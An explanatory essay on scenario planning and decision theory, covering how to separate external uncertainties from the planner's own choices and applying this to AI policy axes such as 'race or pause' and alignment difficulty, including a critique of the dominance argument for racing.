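# Uncertainties and choices in AI scenario axes

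## What a scenario axis is for

Scenario planning is a method for making decisions when nobody can confidently predict how the surrounding world will change. Planners write a small set of contrasting futures, called a scenario set, and work out how each of their options would fare in each one. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to the 1950s, when the French government, the US military and the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, adopted it. The oil company Royal Dutch Shell brought it into business in the 1970s. Governments now also apply it to AI. In July 2026 the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) set out five scenarios for AI in 2030 so that officials could test their policies against them, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out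 five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). The scenarios range from slow progress with less disruption than expected to a take-off in AI progress.

Planners disagree about what counts as a scenario. *The current state of scenario development*, a 2007 survey of techniques by Bishop, Hines and Collins, found more than two dozen definitions and settled for a loose one: a description of a possible future state, a story of how such a state might come about, or both. The futures researchers Spaniol and Rowland, quoted in Crawford's *A Comprehensive Scenario Intervention Typology*, are stricter. They say scenarios lie in the future, are plausible, take the form of a story, come in sets of meaningful alternatives, and refer to "external forces". The loose definition doesn't require external forces, so it covers stories about what the planners themselves decide to do as well as stories about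 what happens to them. The difficulty with many AI scenarios begins with treating both as scenarios.

A forecaster tries to say which future will happen. GO-Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a guide for civil servants, describes most forecasting models as projections of past trends. Users can change an assumption such as economic growth to get high, medium and low results, but the model still rests on a fixed view of how the system works, and it becomes less reliable over the longer term as the world changes. In *Scenarios* (1985), Pierre Wack, who from 1971 to 1981 ran the Shell division that studied the business environment, thought forecasts were dangerous because they are so often right. They work while conditions stay much the same but fail when conditions shift sharply, which is when a company most needs them. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent forecasters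 was that US national product would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it fell by 1.8%.

A set of four scenarios can also fail. Wack criticized sets that merely put two numbers on an obvious unknown, such as oil at $20 or $40 a barrel, because managers learn nothing from them. The value of a set therefore depends heavily on what the planners choose to vary.

### The two-by-two method

The usual way to choose scenarios is with a two-by-two matrix. Bishop and colleagues call it the default technique and regret that most practitioners do not know it is only one of many. The scenario consultant Jay Ogilvy described the procedure in *Scenario Planning and Strategic Forecasting* (2015), a column for the geopolitical forecasting company Stratfor, and illustrated it with a 1984 set of scenarios for one of the three big Detroit carmakers.

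The process begins when the scenario user, the person or body whose decisions the scenarios should inform, names the decision at hand, such as whether to buy a certain company or build a factory outside São Paulo. Ogilvy puts this step first because the decision determines what is relevant.

The team then lists everything that might affect the answer. The first 30 or 40 items concern customers, suppliers, competitors and the like, and most of them would appear in an ordinary business plan. The next items are larger forces, such as war, migration, new technology and currency movements. People have usually run out of ideas by 70 or 80 items.

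Some items on the list are hardly uncertain, and the team has to rule them out as axes because they belong in every scenario and so cannot distinguish one from another. Wack called these predetermined elements, meaning events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to unfold. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper basin of the Ganges, anyone who knows about it also knows that something extraordinary will happen at Rishikesh, in the foothills of the Himalayas, within two days, at Allahabad three or four days later, and at Benares two days after that. In planning, the standard example is demography, since most of the people who will be old in twenty years are alive now.

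The sorting can take research. Iranian policy had looked like an open question, but Wack and his colleagues could largely predict it by comparing Iran's projected oil output with the discoveries they expected there. Reserves would grow for about five years and then shrink, and the number of years' supply left would drop quickly under every scenario. They concluded that Iran would switch from expanding production to raising prices. This kind of reasoning went into Shell's well-known oil scenarios of 1972.

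The team members vote on how much each remaining item matters to the decision and how uncertain it is, group related items, and take two from the top of the list. These two become the scenario axes, the dimensions along which the futures differ. The Detroit team chose the price of fuel and consumers' values, and crossing them gave four futures.

| | Traditional consumer values | Non-traditional consumer values |
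| --- | --- | --- |
| **Low fuel price** | The future Detroit had planned on for decades | Cheap fuel, changed tastes |
| **High fuel price** | Expensive fuel, familiar tastes | Expensive fuel, changed tastes |

A small group of writers turns each cell into a story, which can take weeks or even months. Ogilvy calls the top left cell the "official future", the one an organisation plans for without noticing that it is an assumption. The other three are meant to test that assumption.

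In the last step, a second workshop, the company tests its options (the courses of action open to it) against each future. If an option looks good in all or most of them, Ogilvy advises starting on it immediately. If none does, the company prepares a plan for each future and watches for early signs of which one is arriving. By his account, the carmaker began to think harder about smaller cars, minivans and SUVs. None of those vehicles appears on an axis. Fuel prices and tastes vary across the four futures while the product line stays the same, so any difference in how a minivan sells comes from the conditions. Ogilvy gives no figures for what the exercise earned, so the case explains the method but doesn't show that it is profitable.

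Organisations often do a poor job of using scenarios to inform strategy. Wade and others studied the public reports of 24 major Australian companies, which have to do scenario work on climate change. According to a summary by Chermack and colleagues, most companies gave little detail about how their scenarios had informed strategy, and only some could point to a concrete shift in investment, business model or risk management.

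It is also fair to object that the matrix has only two axes. Five uncertainties with three possible values each give 3⁵, or 243, combinations. Bishop and colleagues describe a broader technique, morphological analysis, that considers all of them but is much harder to handle. They credit Wack with creating the two-by-two matrix, but he reported poor results from an early trial. At Shell's French company, he crossed the supply of natural gas (large or small) with the French rules on oil (unchanged or liberalised) and got "obvious, simplistic, and conflicting strategic solutions". He learned from the failure to study uncertainties until he could separate out the predetermined parts.

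The second axis of that French matrix was a decision, a detail that matters for AI. The decision belonged to the French government, and Shell's managers in France had to accept whatever it chose, so they could plan around it much as they planned around the gas supply.

### The wind tunnel and the hand of cards

The options should stay off the axes because the scenarios are there to test them. Kees van der Heijden's *Scenarios, Strategy, and the Strategy Process* compares this to aircraft design. Engineers cannot work out an aircraft's behaviour from equations alone, and the aircraft has to climb, cruise, land and cope with crosswinds. So they put a model in a wind tunnel, vary the air, and change the model based on what they measure. The strategy is like the model aircraft, and the scenarios are like the test conditions. Although the engineers set the wind in the tunnel, nobody sets it in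 flight. Similarly, a scenario writer can specify a high oil price that the company has no power to bring about.

British civil servants still use this picture. GO-Science defines policy stress-testing as trying options against scenarios, trends or events to see how they stand up to "a range of possible external conditions". The facilitators' worksheet, *Policy Stress-testing*, gives "wind-tunnelling" as another name for the exercise.

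Van der Heijden lays the test out as a table, with a row for each strategy and a column for each scenario. His example is a multinational company in South Africa in the early 1990s, under considerable pressure to leave. It had four strategies: pull out, carry on as it was, make only short-term investments, or invest for the long term. The columns were the Mont Fleur exercise's four scenarios for the country: a non-representative government stayed in power, a weak government presided over a long transition, a popular government spent more than the country could sustain, or diverse groups slowly improved things together. Reading along a row, the managers could see how much a strategy's results varied across the scenarios, and so how risky it was.

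He warns them against picking the most likely column and planning for that, and dismisses probabilities for one-off events as "untestable, arbitrary, and meaningless". Many people in the field would disagree, and Bishop and colleagues list a family of techniques, called cross-impact analysis, for calculating how likely different futures are. The table has the same layout with or without probabilities, with what happens to the company in the columns and what the company does in the rows.

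Van der Heijden argues that scenarios written for someone else rarely suit one's own strategy, just as a wind tunnel set up for one aircraft may be useless for another. If they do suit it, that is a coincidence, and outsiders mostly find them dull. His South African example doesn't fit this rule perfectly, since the Mont Fleur group wrote its scenarios about a country and the company borrowed them. The company could use them because each column in the table depended on things it had no power to decide. A South African finance minister reading the same table would have been in a different position, because whether the government overspends is largely the minister's own decision.

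In the same 2015 Stratfor column, Ogilvy draws the distinction with a card game: "Think of scenarios as different hands of cards you might be dealt". Strategies are the ways one plays them. He also uses the wind tunnel, for checking a strategy that already exists. The analogies differ in that a card player sees the hand before playing it, which fits the advice to keep a plan ready for each future and wait for the signs, whereas an aircraft designer has to commit to a shape before knowing the weather. The card game also includes other players, who have no equivalent in the wind tunnel.

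Experienced planners can slip from describing outside conditions to describing their own choices without noticing. Chermack and colleagues retell a case study by González and Heracleous of NASA's Johnson Space Center, whose new director asked in 2005 for a twenty-year strategy. A team wrote three futures that took in the growth of commercial and foreign spaceflight. The Center's leaders, many of whom thought commercial human spaceflight unrealistic, rejected them at a retreat in 2006 and wrote alternatives based on destinations for human spaceflight, which was how the Center had always planned. But the team's futures were not purely external either. They centred on program management, excellence in operations, and a role linking NASA with outside partners, which all sound as much like choices for the Center as conditions it might face. The third idea eventually took hold, and partnerships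 with industry followed.

### Race or pause

In AI scenarios, the leading AI companies are the few firms that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Superintelligence means AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Alignment means the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, or success in doing so. To race is to develop AI as fast as possible to stay ahead of rival companies or countries. A pause, or slowdown, is a deliberate halt or delay in developing more capable AI.

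A matrix with "race or pause" on one axis and "alignment proves easy or hard" on the other has the same form as Detroit's, with two important unknowns and four futures. A hospital planning its staffing could use it as it stands, because the hospital has no more say over the pace of AI development than a carmaker has over the price of oil. For the head of a leading AI company, the difficulty of alignment is still an unknown, but whether to race is something the company can decide, at least for itself.

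A diagram of scenario axes doesn't show whether an axis is an uncertainty or a choice for a particular reader. Bishop and colleagues point out that a probability tree and a decision tree have the same form, although the first branches into possible events and the second into decisions. "Race or pause" can also be either an uncertainty or a choice, depending on who is reading, and for a government with AI companies on its territory it may be partly both.

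## Uncertainties, choices and other people's choices

An external uncertainty is an important unknown that the scenario user cannot settle by choosing. A decision variable is something the user does settle by choosing. An other-actor decision is a choice that someone else makes, though the user may be able to influence it. These categories depend on who the user is, so a train fare can be an external uncertainty for a commuter and a decision variable for the railway.

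Deciding something is different from finding it out. An oil company can pay for a survey to learn how much oil a field holds, but the survey doesn't change the amount. That amount is an external uncertainty before the survey and a known fact afterwards, and the company never decides it.

To classify borderline cases, let X be the unknown, a any action open to the user, and P(X = x | a) the probability that X takes the value x if the user does a. The user controls X if, for every value x, some action makes this probability 1, or close enough to 1 for planning. The user has influence if the probability varies with the action but the user can't guarantee every value. If the probability is the same whatever the user does, the user has neither.

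The action has to cause the change in probability. Farmers who bring in their hay early see more rain afterwards than farmers who wait, but that is because they have read the forecast, not because haymaking affects the weather. Control also has to cover every value. Someone with a veto can make an agreement fail but can't ensure that it succeeds, so they have only influence over it. Read literally, the definition puts almost nothing under "neither", since even one letter to a newspaper might shift public opinion slightly. For planning, influence counts only if it is strong enough to change which option looks best.

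The definitions overlap. The French oil rules on Wack's early matrix were another actor's decision and also, for Shell's managers in France, an external uncertainty. But other people's decisions aren't always uncertain. Wack's team could predict Iran's switch to higher prices well enough to count it as predetermined.

*Global-Change Scenarios* (Parson, Burkett, Fisher-Vanden and colleagues, 2007), a report for the US government's climate research programme, turns this into working rules. To a user who can't influence them, other people's decisions are like events that nobody chose. If the planners can predict such a decision with confidence, they can write it into every scenario. If they can't, they should vary it across scenarios when it matters a great deal to the user, and can use a best guess when it matters little. The user's own decisions stay out of the scenarios, as in the wind tunnel.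 The XLRM framework, a checklist for planning under uncertainty, likewise lists uncertainties and the user's options separately.

### Climate policy as a choice and as an uncertainty

The same policy can be a choice for one decision-maker and an uncertainty for another. Parson (2008), in *Useful global-change scenarios*, sorts decision-makers on climate change into three groups: managers of things the climate affects, such as water systems and coasts; national policy-makers; and energy managers, including fuel producers, investors in power stations and developers of new energy technology.

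An energy investor's main uncertainty is climate policy. A power station runs for decades, and its value depends on the rules in force over that time. Investors therefore need scenarios that differ in policy, market conditions and technology. According to *Global-Change Scenarios*, these scenarios can leave out the climate itself, because emissions and climate damage affect investors' decisions only by making strict policy more or less likely.

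National officials choose that policy, at least for their own country. According to Parson, they need to know how their country's emissions are likely to develop, what determines the cost and effectiveness of measures to cut them, and what other nations might do. Scenarios that differed only in how strict national policy became would suit an investor well, but they would give the officials a list of their own options and little information about the conditions in which they would be acting.

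A water manager needs a different kind of scenario, which can take the world's emissions as given because nothing a city does about heatwaves or reservoirs will noticeably change them. For example, researchers studying how climate change affects health in the New York region took two emissions scenarios from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, and worked out what they meant for local heat and air quality.

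Even where all these users need the same variable, they need different ranges of it. For example, a water manager may reasonably assume that governments will make some effort to cut world emissions, and may leave out the most extreme paths. *Global-Change Scenarios* explains that decades of rapid growth in emissions would probably bring visible damage and political pressure to act. The officials who decide how much to cut can't assume this effort, because they are deciding whether to make it. They need to see the consequences of every level of effort they might plausibly consider, including no new measures and the repeal of old ones.

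A single ministry can also have different degrees of power over closely connected variables. It may control its country's carbon price, influence the country's emissions, and have almost no effect on global emissions if the country is small.

There was little practice against which to test these arguments about what users need. Parson knew of no published scenarios that gave national officials the wider context for their choices, and none that met the needs of energy investors. Investors might have had their own, since competition gives them reason to keep such work private. But the central point doesn't depend on how widely it has been applied. It is a mistake for an investor to treat the carbon price as their own choice, or for a finance minister to treat it as outside their control.

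### Four ways of drawing the line

Planners have drawn this line in several ways, and not always in the same place. Van der Heijden first separates an organisation's "self" from its environment. His 1996 book *Scenarios: The Art of Strategic Conversation* divides that environment in two. The transactional environment contains the customers, competitors, regulators and others that the organisation deals with and whose behaviour it can affect. The contextual environment, which scenarios mainly describe, contains whatever affects the organisation but is beyond its influence. *Global-Change Scenarios* quotes his view that what happens in scenarios is "essentially outside our own control".

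The idea goes back to Emery and Trist, in a 1965 paper reprinted in *Organization Change*. They labelled the organisation 1 and its environment 2, which gave four kinds of link. L11 covers processes inside the organisation, L12 and L21 cover exchanges between the organisation and its environment, and L22 covers links between parts of the environment. For example, a merger between two of a company's suppliers, which the company may learn about from the news, is an L22 event.

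A government can be part of an organization's transactional environment or part of its context. Van der Heijden suggests that an oil company might do better to see its main customer as the government that awards drilling concessions, since winning the concession decides its success. That government is in the company's transactional environment, whereas for Shell's managers in France, the government was part of the context.

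In *Scenario types and techniques*, Börjeson, Höjer, Dreborg and colleagues (2006) divide scenarios by the question the user wants to answer: what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a target. Scenarios about what can happen are either external or strategic. External scenarios cover only factors beyond the relevant actors' control. Strategic scenarios also include measures the intended user could take and their consequences. Van der Heijden would keep the user's choices out of scenarios, but Börjeson and colleagues allow them in this separate type.

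*The structure of uncertainty in future low carbon pathways* (Hughes, Strachan and Gross, 2013) divides the elements of low-carbon scenarios into three categories. Predetermined elements, in Wack's sense, include power stations that will run until the end of their working lives. Actor-contingent elements depend on the choices of identifiable people or bodies within the system under study. Non-actor-contingent elements, such as an unexpected technical breakthrough, are outside those actors' control. The paper argues that each category calls for a different policy response, and that separating them makes scenarios more useful to policy-makers.

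The fourth scheme, the Strategic Choice Approach, comes from public planning. John Friend and Allen Hickling developed it in the 1960s and 1970s by working with planners on real policy problems in several countries (Hobbs 2023). The Institute for Manufacturing's online guide, *Strategic Choice Approach*, lists three kinds of uncertainty that the approach separates, which concern the working environment, guiding values, and related choices. A housing department might not know how fast the local population will grow, how much weight its councillors put on green space, or whether the highways authority will build a bypass past the site. Friend and Hickling's *Planning under Pressure* (1987) gives a different remedy for each kind of uncertainty. The department can commission research on the population and ask the councillors for guidance on their priorities. It has to talk to the highways authority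 about the bypass, and the two might then plan together.

The differences show up when all four schemes are applied to one item, such as a national carbon price.

| | For a power company | For the ministry that sets the price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Van der Heijden | Contextual, or transactional if the company can sway it | Part of the ministry's own strategy |
| Börjeson and colleagues | External factor | Measure in a strategic scenario |
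| Hughes and colleagues | Actor-contingent | Actor-contingent |
| Friend and Hickling | Related choice | The decision at hand |

Only Hughes and colleagues give the carbon price the same label in both columns, because they ask whether some actor in the system can choose it, not whether the user can. This does little harm when the reader is a national government, as it usually is for national energy scenarios, but a power company that took "actor-contingent" to mean "up to us" would make a serious mistake. Still, the label records that a person or body could choose differently, which "external uncertainty" leaves out. A voter or a lobbyist needs to know that, so it makes sense to ask of any axis whether the user can settle it and, if not, whether anyone else can.

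Van der Heijden differs from Börjeson and colleagues on how to treat decisions that the user can influence but not make. Van der Heijden separates the two environments by what the company can influence, so a regulator that listens to the company belongs to the nearer one. The 2006 typology uses control instead, so the same regulator counts as external, like the weather. Friend and Hickling avoid the dispute by asking what would reduce the uncertainty. They also include uncertainty about the user's own values, which has no clear place in the other three schemes. For example, a government may not have decided how much economic growth it would give up for a lower risk of disaster, and research on the outside world can't settle that.

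Planners' habits also reflect who they have worked for. *The Methodological Basis for Low Carbon Scenarios* (Hughes, 2011) describes how French state planners in the 1950s looked for things their government could influence, while RAND and later Shell studied events from outside.

### Who controls what in AI

The table below applies the test of control and influence to six unknowns about AI for four possible users. Alignment difficulty here means how hard it is to align a given AI system design. A verified slowdown is an agreement under which the United States and China both slow the development of more capable AI and can each check that the other is doing so. The AI law is the law of the mid-sized country in the fourth column.

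| | US president | Head of a leading AI company | Government of a mid-sized country | Private foundation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Alignment difficulty** | Neither: federal money can uncover the answer sooner but can't change it | Neither: the company picks a design, but not how hard that design is to align | Neither: no law makes the problem easier | Neither: grants buy research, not a particular result |
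| **Chip costs** | Influence: tariffs, subsidies and export controls move prices | Influence: the company places huge orders and may design its own chips | Neither: it pays the world price | Neither: it buys too few chips to matter |
| **Verified US–China slowdown** | Influence: can refuse alone, but needs China in order to agree | Influence: can lobby, and can open its data centres to inspectors | Influence: can host talks and lend inspectors | Influence: can pay for research on inspection methods |
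| **One company's release decision** | Influence: can press the company, and forbid the release where a law allows it | Control at their own company, influence at a rival | Influence: can keep the product out of its own market | Neither: grants work more slowly than release decisions |
| **Public backlash** | Influence: speeches and jobs policy can calm or feed it | Influence: the company's conduct and accidents can provoke it | Influence: it can protect people at home who lose work | Influence: can fund campaigns and journalism |
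| **The mid-sized country's AI law** | Influence: can offer or withhold trade terms | Influence: can lobby, or threaten to withdraw products | Control, if it has a majority in parliament | Influence: can fund advisers and model laws |

Some of these marks are open to argument. The Netherlands is a mid-sized country, but it is home to ASML, which makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, so the Dutch government has more say over chip costs than most. The marks also depend on wording, so a planner who wants an external uncertainty for an axis has to word it carefully. "Alignment difficulty" gets "neither" in every column, but "whether companies align their systems in time" would get "influence" in every column, because money and effort affect how soon researchers solve a problem even if they don't affect how hard it is.

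Only two of the 24 cells are marked "control", and both come with a condition. Seven are marked "neither". The other 15 are marked "influence", so dividing the table into uncertainties and choices would misdescribe most of it. The slowdown row has no "control" cell, although a slowdown would consist entirely of people's choices. Either of the two governments could prevent a slowdown, but neither could bring one about alone.

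Influence also varies greatly in degree. A US president and a private foundation both have some influence over a slowdown, but the president can open negotiations next week, while the foundation can pay for a study. Whether the foundation's influence matters depends on what it is deciding. If it is choosing between AI tools for rural clinics and AI tools for schools, its grants won't affect relations between Washington and Beijing, so it can treat the slowdown as an external uncertainty. But if one of its options is to fund research on how inspectors could detect hidden data centres, its choice might affect the chance of a slowdown.

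Alignment difficulty is the only row that could be an axis for all four users. The country's AI law would work as an axis for a company deciding whether to open an office there, but for the government that drafts it, the law is a choice.

### Influence without control

A government has some influence over other countries' policy choices but does not control them. For officials negotiating an international climate agreement, *Global-Change Scenarios* recommends presenting alternative approaches to cutting world emissions as choices. For officials setting national policy on its own, it recommends presenting the decisions of other major nations as uncertainties. The same officials may therefore need two sets of scenarios.

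A US president considering an AI slowdown has to treat Chinese policy in two different ways. In talks with China, it is part of a joint choice, and the two sides can compare draft agreements as options. When the president decides how much to spend on defences against AI-assisted cyberattacks, Chinese policy is an uncertainty to prepare for. A single diagram with "slowdown" and "no slowdown" at the ends of an axis isn't suitable for both decisions, because the president is choosing between the ends in the talks but doesn't know which will happen when setting the defence budget.

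It often helps to split the variable. The president controls what the United States offers. China's reply is an other-actor decision, and the president doesn't know China's response rule, which is how China would respond to each possible US action. China might slow down only if the United States accepts inspections first, sign anything and cheat, or carry on regardless. Each rule covers every offer the president could make, so it can stay the same while the president compares offers. The offer therefore belongs with the options and the rule in the scenarios.

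A president can also change the rule itself, for instance by building trust over several years. Planners can account for this by adding trust-building to the list of options and describing how China would respond to it. With more actors and longer periods, this soon becomes unmanageable, and planners have to decide which influence to ignore. *Global-Change Scenarios* does this with energy investors, who have some say over climate policy, but probably not so much that their scenarios must allow for their own lobbying.

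Before the 1973 oil crisis, Shell's planners concluded that a shortage was almost certain unless the oil-importing countries acted together to cut their consumption sharply. Hughes recounts that the company lobbied governments to do so and failed. Because Shell had only a little influence over the outcome, its managers needed a plan for the shortage even while the company tried to prevent it.

### "Humanity" as the user

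Writing about AI often addresses everyone at once, as in "we should slow down". If humanity were the scenario user, most of the table would change. Release decisions, laws and a slowdown would become decision variables, and only facts such as alignment difficulty would stay external. *Global-Change Scenarios* makes a similar point about climate planning. When countries coordinate their decisions globally, there is no "elsewhere" whose policies planners have to guess, though they may still need to allow for countries that don't keep their commitments.

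The same report also observes that climate change has no single global decision-maker, and neither does AI. An electorate chooses a government, but each voter controls only one ballot and would plan badly by assuming control of the result. A collective counts as a scenario user only if one can name the body that would choose and its procedure for choosing. A treaty conference qualifies. Its delegates can choose between draft texts, so scenarios for them could treat the pace of AI development as an option and each country's compliance as an uncertainty. Humanity does not qualify, because "humanity pauses" describes the result of many other-actor decisions without identifying who makes them.

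Asking what everyone would do if they could coordinate can still be useful, because the answer gives negotiators something to aim for. But each reader who adopts that aim has to check their own column to see what they can do about it.

### Reports with no named user

Public reports on AI are often written without a particular user in mind. Börjeson and colleagues count as scenario users the people who write scenarios, the people who pick up existing ones, and the people they are addressed to, even if those people never asked for them. This fits how reports circulate, but it means that the same axis can be a choice for one user of a report, an uncertainty for another, and something in between for a third.

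Parson explains that corporate planning has few users and they are easy to identify, so they can help write the scenarios. Climate scenarios have a vast number of potential users with different powers and aims, and scenario writers often don't know who these users are or what they are deciding. Inviting the few who are available may bias the scenarios toward their interests. The problem also arises outside large public exercises. *Global-Change Scenarios* finds that many scenario teams "muddle through" with vague or conflicting ideas of who the user is.

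When authors can't involve their users, Parson wants them to publish a full account of their reasoning and assumptions, including the weak points and disagreements, so that readers can revise the scenarios themselves. He concedes that authors rarely do this, perhaps because it is laborious and sometimes embarrassing. He also proposes that a central body produce the elements that many users share, such as emissions paths, and that local organisations add what their own users need. For AI, many users might share scenarios of alignment difficulty and chip costs, and each might then add the decisions of other actors.

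Even when a report explains why it uses "race or pause" as an axis, readers may not know whether that choice is theirs to make. They also need to know whose decision would move the world from one end of the axis to the other. Naming "policy-makers" as the audience isn't enough, because the term covers both a US president and a minister in Lisbon, and only the president can impose American export controls. GO-Science had an easier task with its five AI scenarios because it wrote them for officials of one government.

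### Choices that become facts

A choice can also change category over time. Before a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, publication is a decision variable for the head of the company. Once strangers have downloaded copies, nobody can recall them, and the published model becomes a predetermined element for everyone, including the company. If the company instead offers the model only through its own servers, it can still withdraw it, so availability remains a decision variable. Whether a choice counts as a fact for planning therefore depends more on how easily the user can reverse it than on whether the user has made it.

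Many choices lie between these extremes. A government can repeal an AI law, but a company planning for next year may safely treat the law as fixed. A power station is fixed for as long as it runs, and then someone has to decide what replaces it. Planners therefore need to state who each classification is for and what date it applies to.

A decision that belongs to a scenario's user today may also belong to someone else later. Officials who set climate policy today will leave office, and their successors will decide whether to continue it. *Global-Change Scenarios* describes the dilemma this creates. It looks irresponsible to assume that later officials will do most of the work, but assuming that they will do nothing can lead today's officials to act too fast and at too high a cost, or to restrict their successors' choices. The report offers two approaches. One is to assume that today's officials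 choose the whole future path, which lets them judge it as a whole. The other is to treat large future decisions as uncertainties, while today's officials consider how to shape the opportunities and incentives that their successors will face.

Assuming that today's officials choose the whole course of an AI slowdown would hide a serious risk. A twenty-year agreement would outlast the term of any US president who signed it, so for most of those years even the person who negotiated it would depend on other people's decisions.

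## Why a choice fails as a test condition

Van der Heijden's table, with a row for each strategy and a column for each scenario, closely resembles one used in decision theory, the study of how to choose when the results are uncertain. The American statistician Leonard Savage set out the standard version in 1954. Its rows are acts, the things the decision-maker can do, and its columns are states, the ways the rest of the world might be. Each cell holds the outcome the decision-maker gets from that act in that state. The encyclopedia article *Decision Theory* explains that the decision-maker chooses only the row, because the column depends on the rest of the world.

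The philosopher Johanna Thoma illustrates the table with someone wondering whether to live on a boat. The acts are moving aboard and staying in their home town, and the states are that the boat is seaworthy and that it isn't. To compare the acts, the person can give each outcome a score, multiply it by the probability of its state, and add the results along each row to get that act's expected score.

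The comparison can go badly wrong if the states depend on the acts. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student who is deciding whether to study for an exam and makes "will pass" and "won't pass" her columns. Whether she is going to pass or fail, she would rather have had fun than studied. Not studying therefore looks better in both columns, and she concludes that she shouldn't study. Her mistake is to ignore the effect of studying on her chance of passing. Schwarz supposes that this chance is 90% if she studies and 20% if she doesn't. With his scores for the outcomes, studying has an expected score of 0.1 and not studying has one of −0.6.

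Schwarz distinguishes several meanings of "independent". A state is logically independent of the acts if every combination of state and act is possible. It is probabilistically independent if learning which act the person chose would leave the probability of the state unchanged, and causally independent if the act has no influence on it. The student's columns are logically independent of her acts, because people sometimes pass without studying or fail after studying, but they are neither probabilistically nor causally independent of them.

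How "race or pause" can fail as a set of columns depends on whose choice it is. A government's own choice isn't logically independent of its acts, while a rival's choice is logically independent of them but may still depend causally on what the government does.

### A government's own pause as a scenario

Suppose a government rates its chance of a good outcome from AI on a scale of 0 to 100. The scores and probabilities in the AI examples below are illustrative. If alignment is easy, racing brings the benefits sooner and a pause wastes a little time. If alignment is hard, racing is likely to leave the country with powerful systems that nobody can control.

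| | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Race** | 90 | 20 |
| **Pause** | 80 | 60 |

At even odds, racing scores 55 on average and pausing scores 70. To prefer racing, the officials would have to put the probability that alignment is easy above 0.8. If research could show them whether alignment is easy before they decided, they would race in the easy case and pause in the hard one, for an average of 75. That knowledge is worth 5 points to them, since always pausing averages 70.

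Suppose the government's planners draw the four-cell diagram with "race or pause" on one axis and alignment difficulty on the other. They give a pause a probability of 0.2. Each racing future then has a probability of 0.4 and each pausing future 0.1, and the average score is 58.

The government can choose an option that scores 55 or one that scores 70, but no option scores 58, the average. The average also obscures the 15-point difference between the two options, and it can change for the wrong reasons. If the planners raised the probability of a pause from 0.2 to 0.9, the average would rise to 68.5, even though neither policy had improved and nobody had learned anything about AI.

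A team that has made a choice into an axis tends to leave it off the list of options and test smaller measures instead. This hides the problem, which would be plain if the planners also listed racing and pausing as options, because half the cells would then describe impossible situations, such as the government pausing in a world where it races. Suppose the team tests a programme to protect AI companies from foreign spies. It adds 6 points if the country races, because the newest systems are worth stealing, and loses 2 if the country pauses, because the money would do more good elsewhere. The average gain, weighted by the planners' probabilities, is 4.4 points, so they recommend the programme. Yet the government's best plan is to pause without the programme, which scores 70, compared with 68 for pausing with it and 61 for racing with it. Because the planners treated the bigger choice as something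 to forecast, they picked a measure that helps only under the worse policy.

The same calculation is correct for someone with no say over the pause, such as a foreign investor, and 58 is a reasonable forecast. If a junior department runs the anti-spying programme and the cabinet decides on the pause, the department may be right to go ahead with the programme. The error arises only when the people who decide on the pause use the department's table.

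### The dominance argument for racing

A common argument for racing is that we should race whatever a rival country does, because if it races, we must not fall behind, and if it pauses, we can pull ahead. The following table expresses this argument in numbers, and the scores are again those of "our" government.

| | The rival races | The rival pauses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **We race** | 40 | 80 |
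| **We pause** | 20 | 70 |

Racing is better by 20 points in the first column and by 10 in the second. Decision theorists say that one act dominates another when it does better in every state. A dominance argument is attractive because it seems to need no probabilities. If racing is better in both cases, the government doesn't have to guess what the rival will do.

The argument has the same form as the student's, and whether it works depends on whether our choice affects the rival's. Suppose the rival would pause with probability 0.8 if we paused and 0.1 if we raced. Our expected score is then 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 20 = 60 if we pause and 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 40 = 44 if we race. Pausing is the dominated act, but it scores 16 points higher because it makes the rival much more likely to pause, which raises our score by 40 or 50 points, while our own pause lowers it by only 10 or 20.

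If the rival pauses with probability 0.3 whatever we do, racing scores 52 and pausing scores 35. Racing also wins at any other fixed probability, by between 10 and 20 points. The dominance argument is therefore sound when the rival's choice doesn't depend on ours.

More generally, let q be the probability that the rival pauses if we pause, and r the probability that it pauses if we race. Pausing scores 20 + 50q and racing scores 40 + 40r, so pausing is better when q is greater than 0.4 + 0.8r. If r is 0.1, q has to exceed 0.48, and if r is 0.3, q has to exceed 0.64. If r is 0.75 or more, pausing is never better, whatever the value of q, because the rival would probably pause even if we raced.

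Two officials can therefore agree on every score in the table and still disagree about whether to race, if one thinks q is 0.7 and the other thinks it is 0.3. Evidence about how the rival has answered past offers, or whether it could verify a pause, is relevant to their disagreement, but the two-column table has no place for it.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey used a nuclear example of the same fallacy in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). A country is deciding whether to arm or disarm, and the columns of its decision table are war and peace. If war comes, a disarmed country suffers occupation while an armed one suffers annihilation, which is worse. If peace lasts, a disarmed country saves the cost of its weapons. Disarming therefore looks better in both columns. Anyone who believes that weapons deter attacks will reject this argument, because they think disarming makes war more likely. The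 example shows that a dominance argument can't settle the matter while its columns depend on its rows, not that deterrence works. In AI, the same flawed argument favours the race.

### Influence and correlation

The probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1 could arise even if neither government influenced the other. Suppose each government pauses when a serious AI accident frightens its voters, regardless of what the other does. The rival might then have paused in 80% of the cases where we paused and 10% of those where we raced. But if we paused in a year without an accident, the rival would carry on. The accident explains both pauses, so it belongs in the states, and the planners should ask what the rival would do with and without one.

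Schwarz describes a well-known case of this kind. Tobacco companies once suggested that a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer, so that smoking doesn't cause cancer itself. In his worked version, a person believes this story and gives smokers an 80% chance of cancer and non-smokers 20%. If the person uses those probabilities directly, smoking scores −7 and not smoking −2. Yet on the person's own beliefs, giving up smoking would prevent nothing and would lose them something they enjoy. (The companies' story was false, which is why giving up is good advice.)

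Causal decision theorists take such cases to show that a choice should depend on what an act would cause. Evidential decision theorists instead use the probability of each state given that the person has chosen the act. The two theories agree about the student, since studying causes passing and is also evidence of it. They disagree when an act is evidence of something good that it does not help cause.

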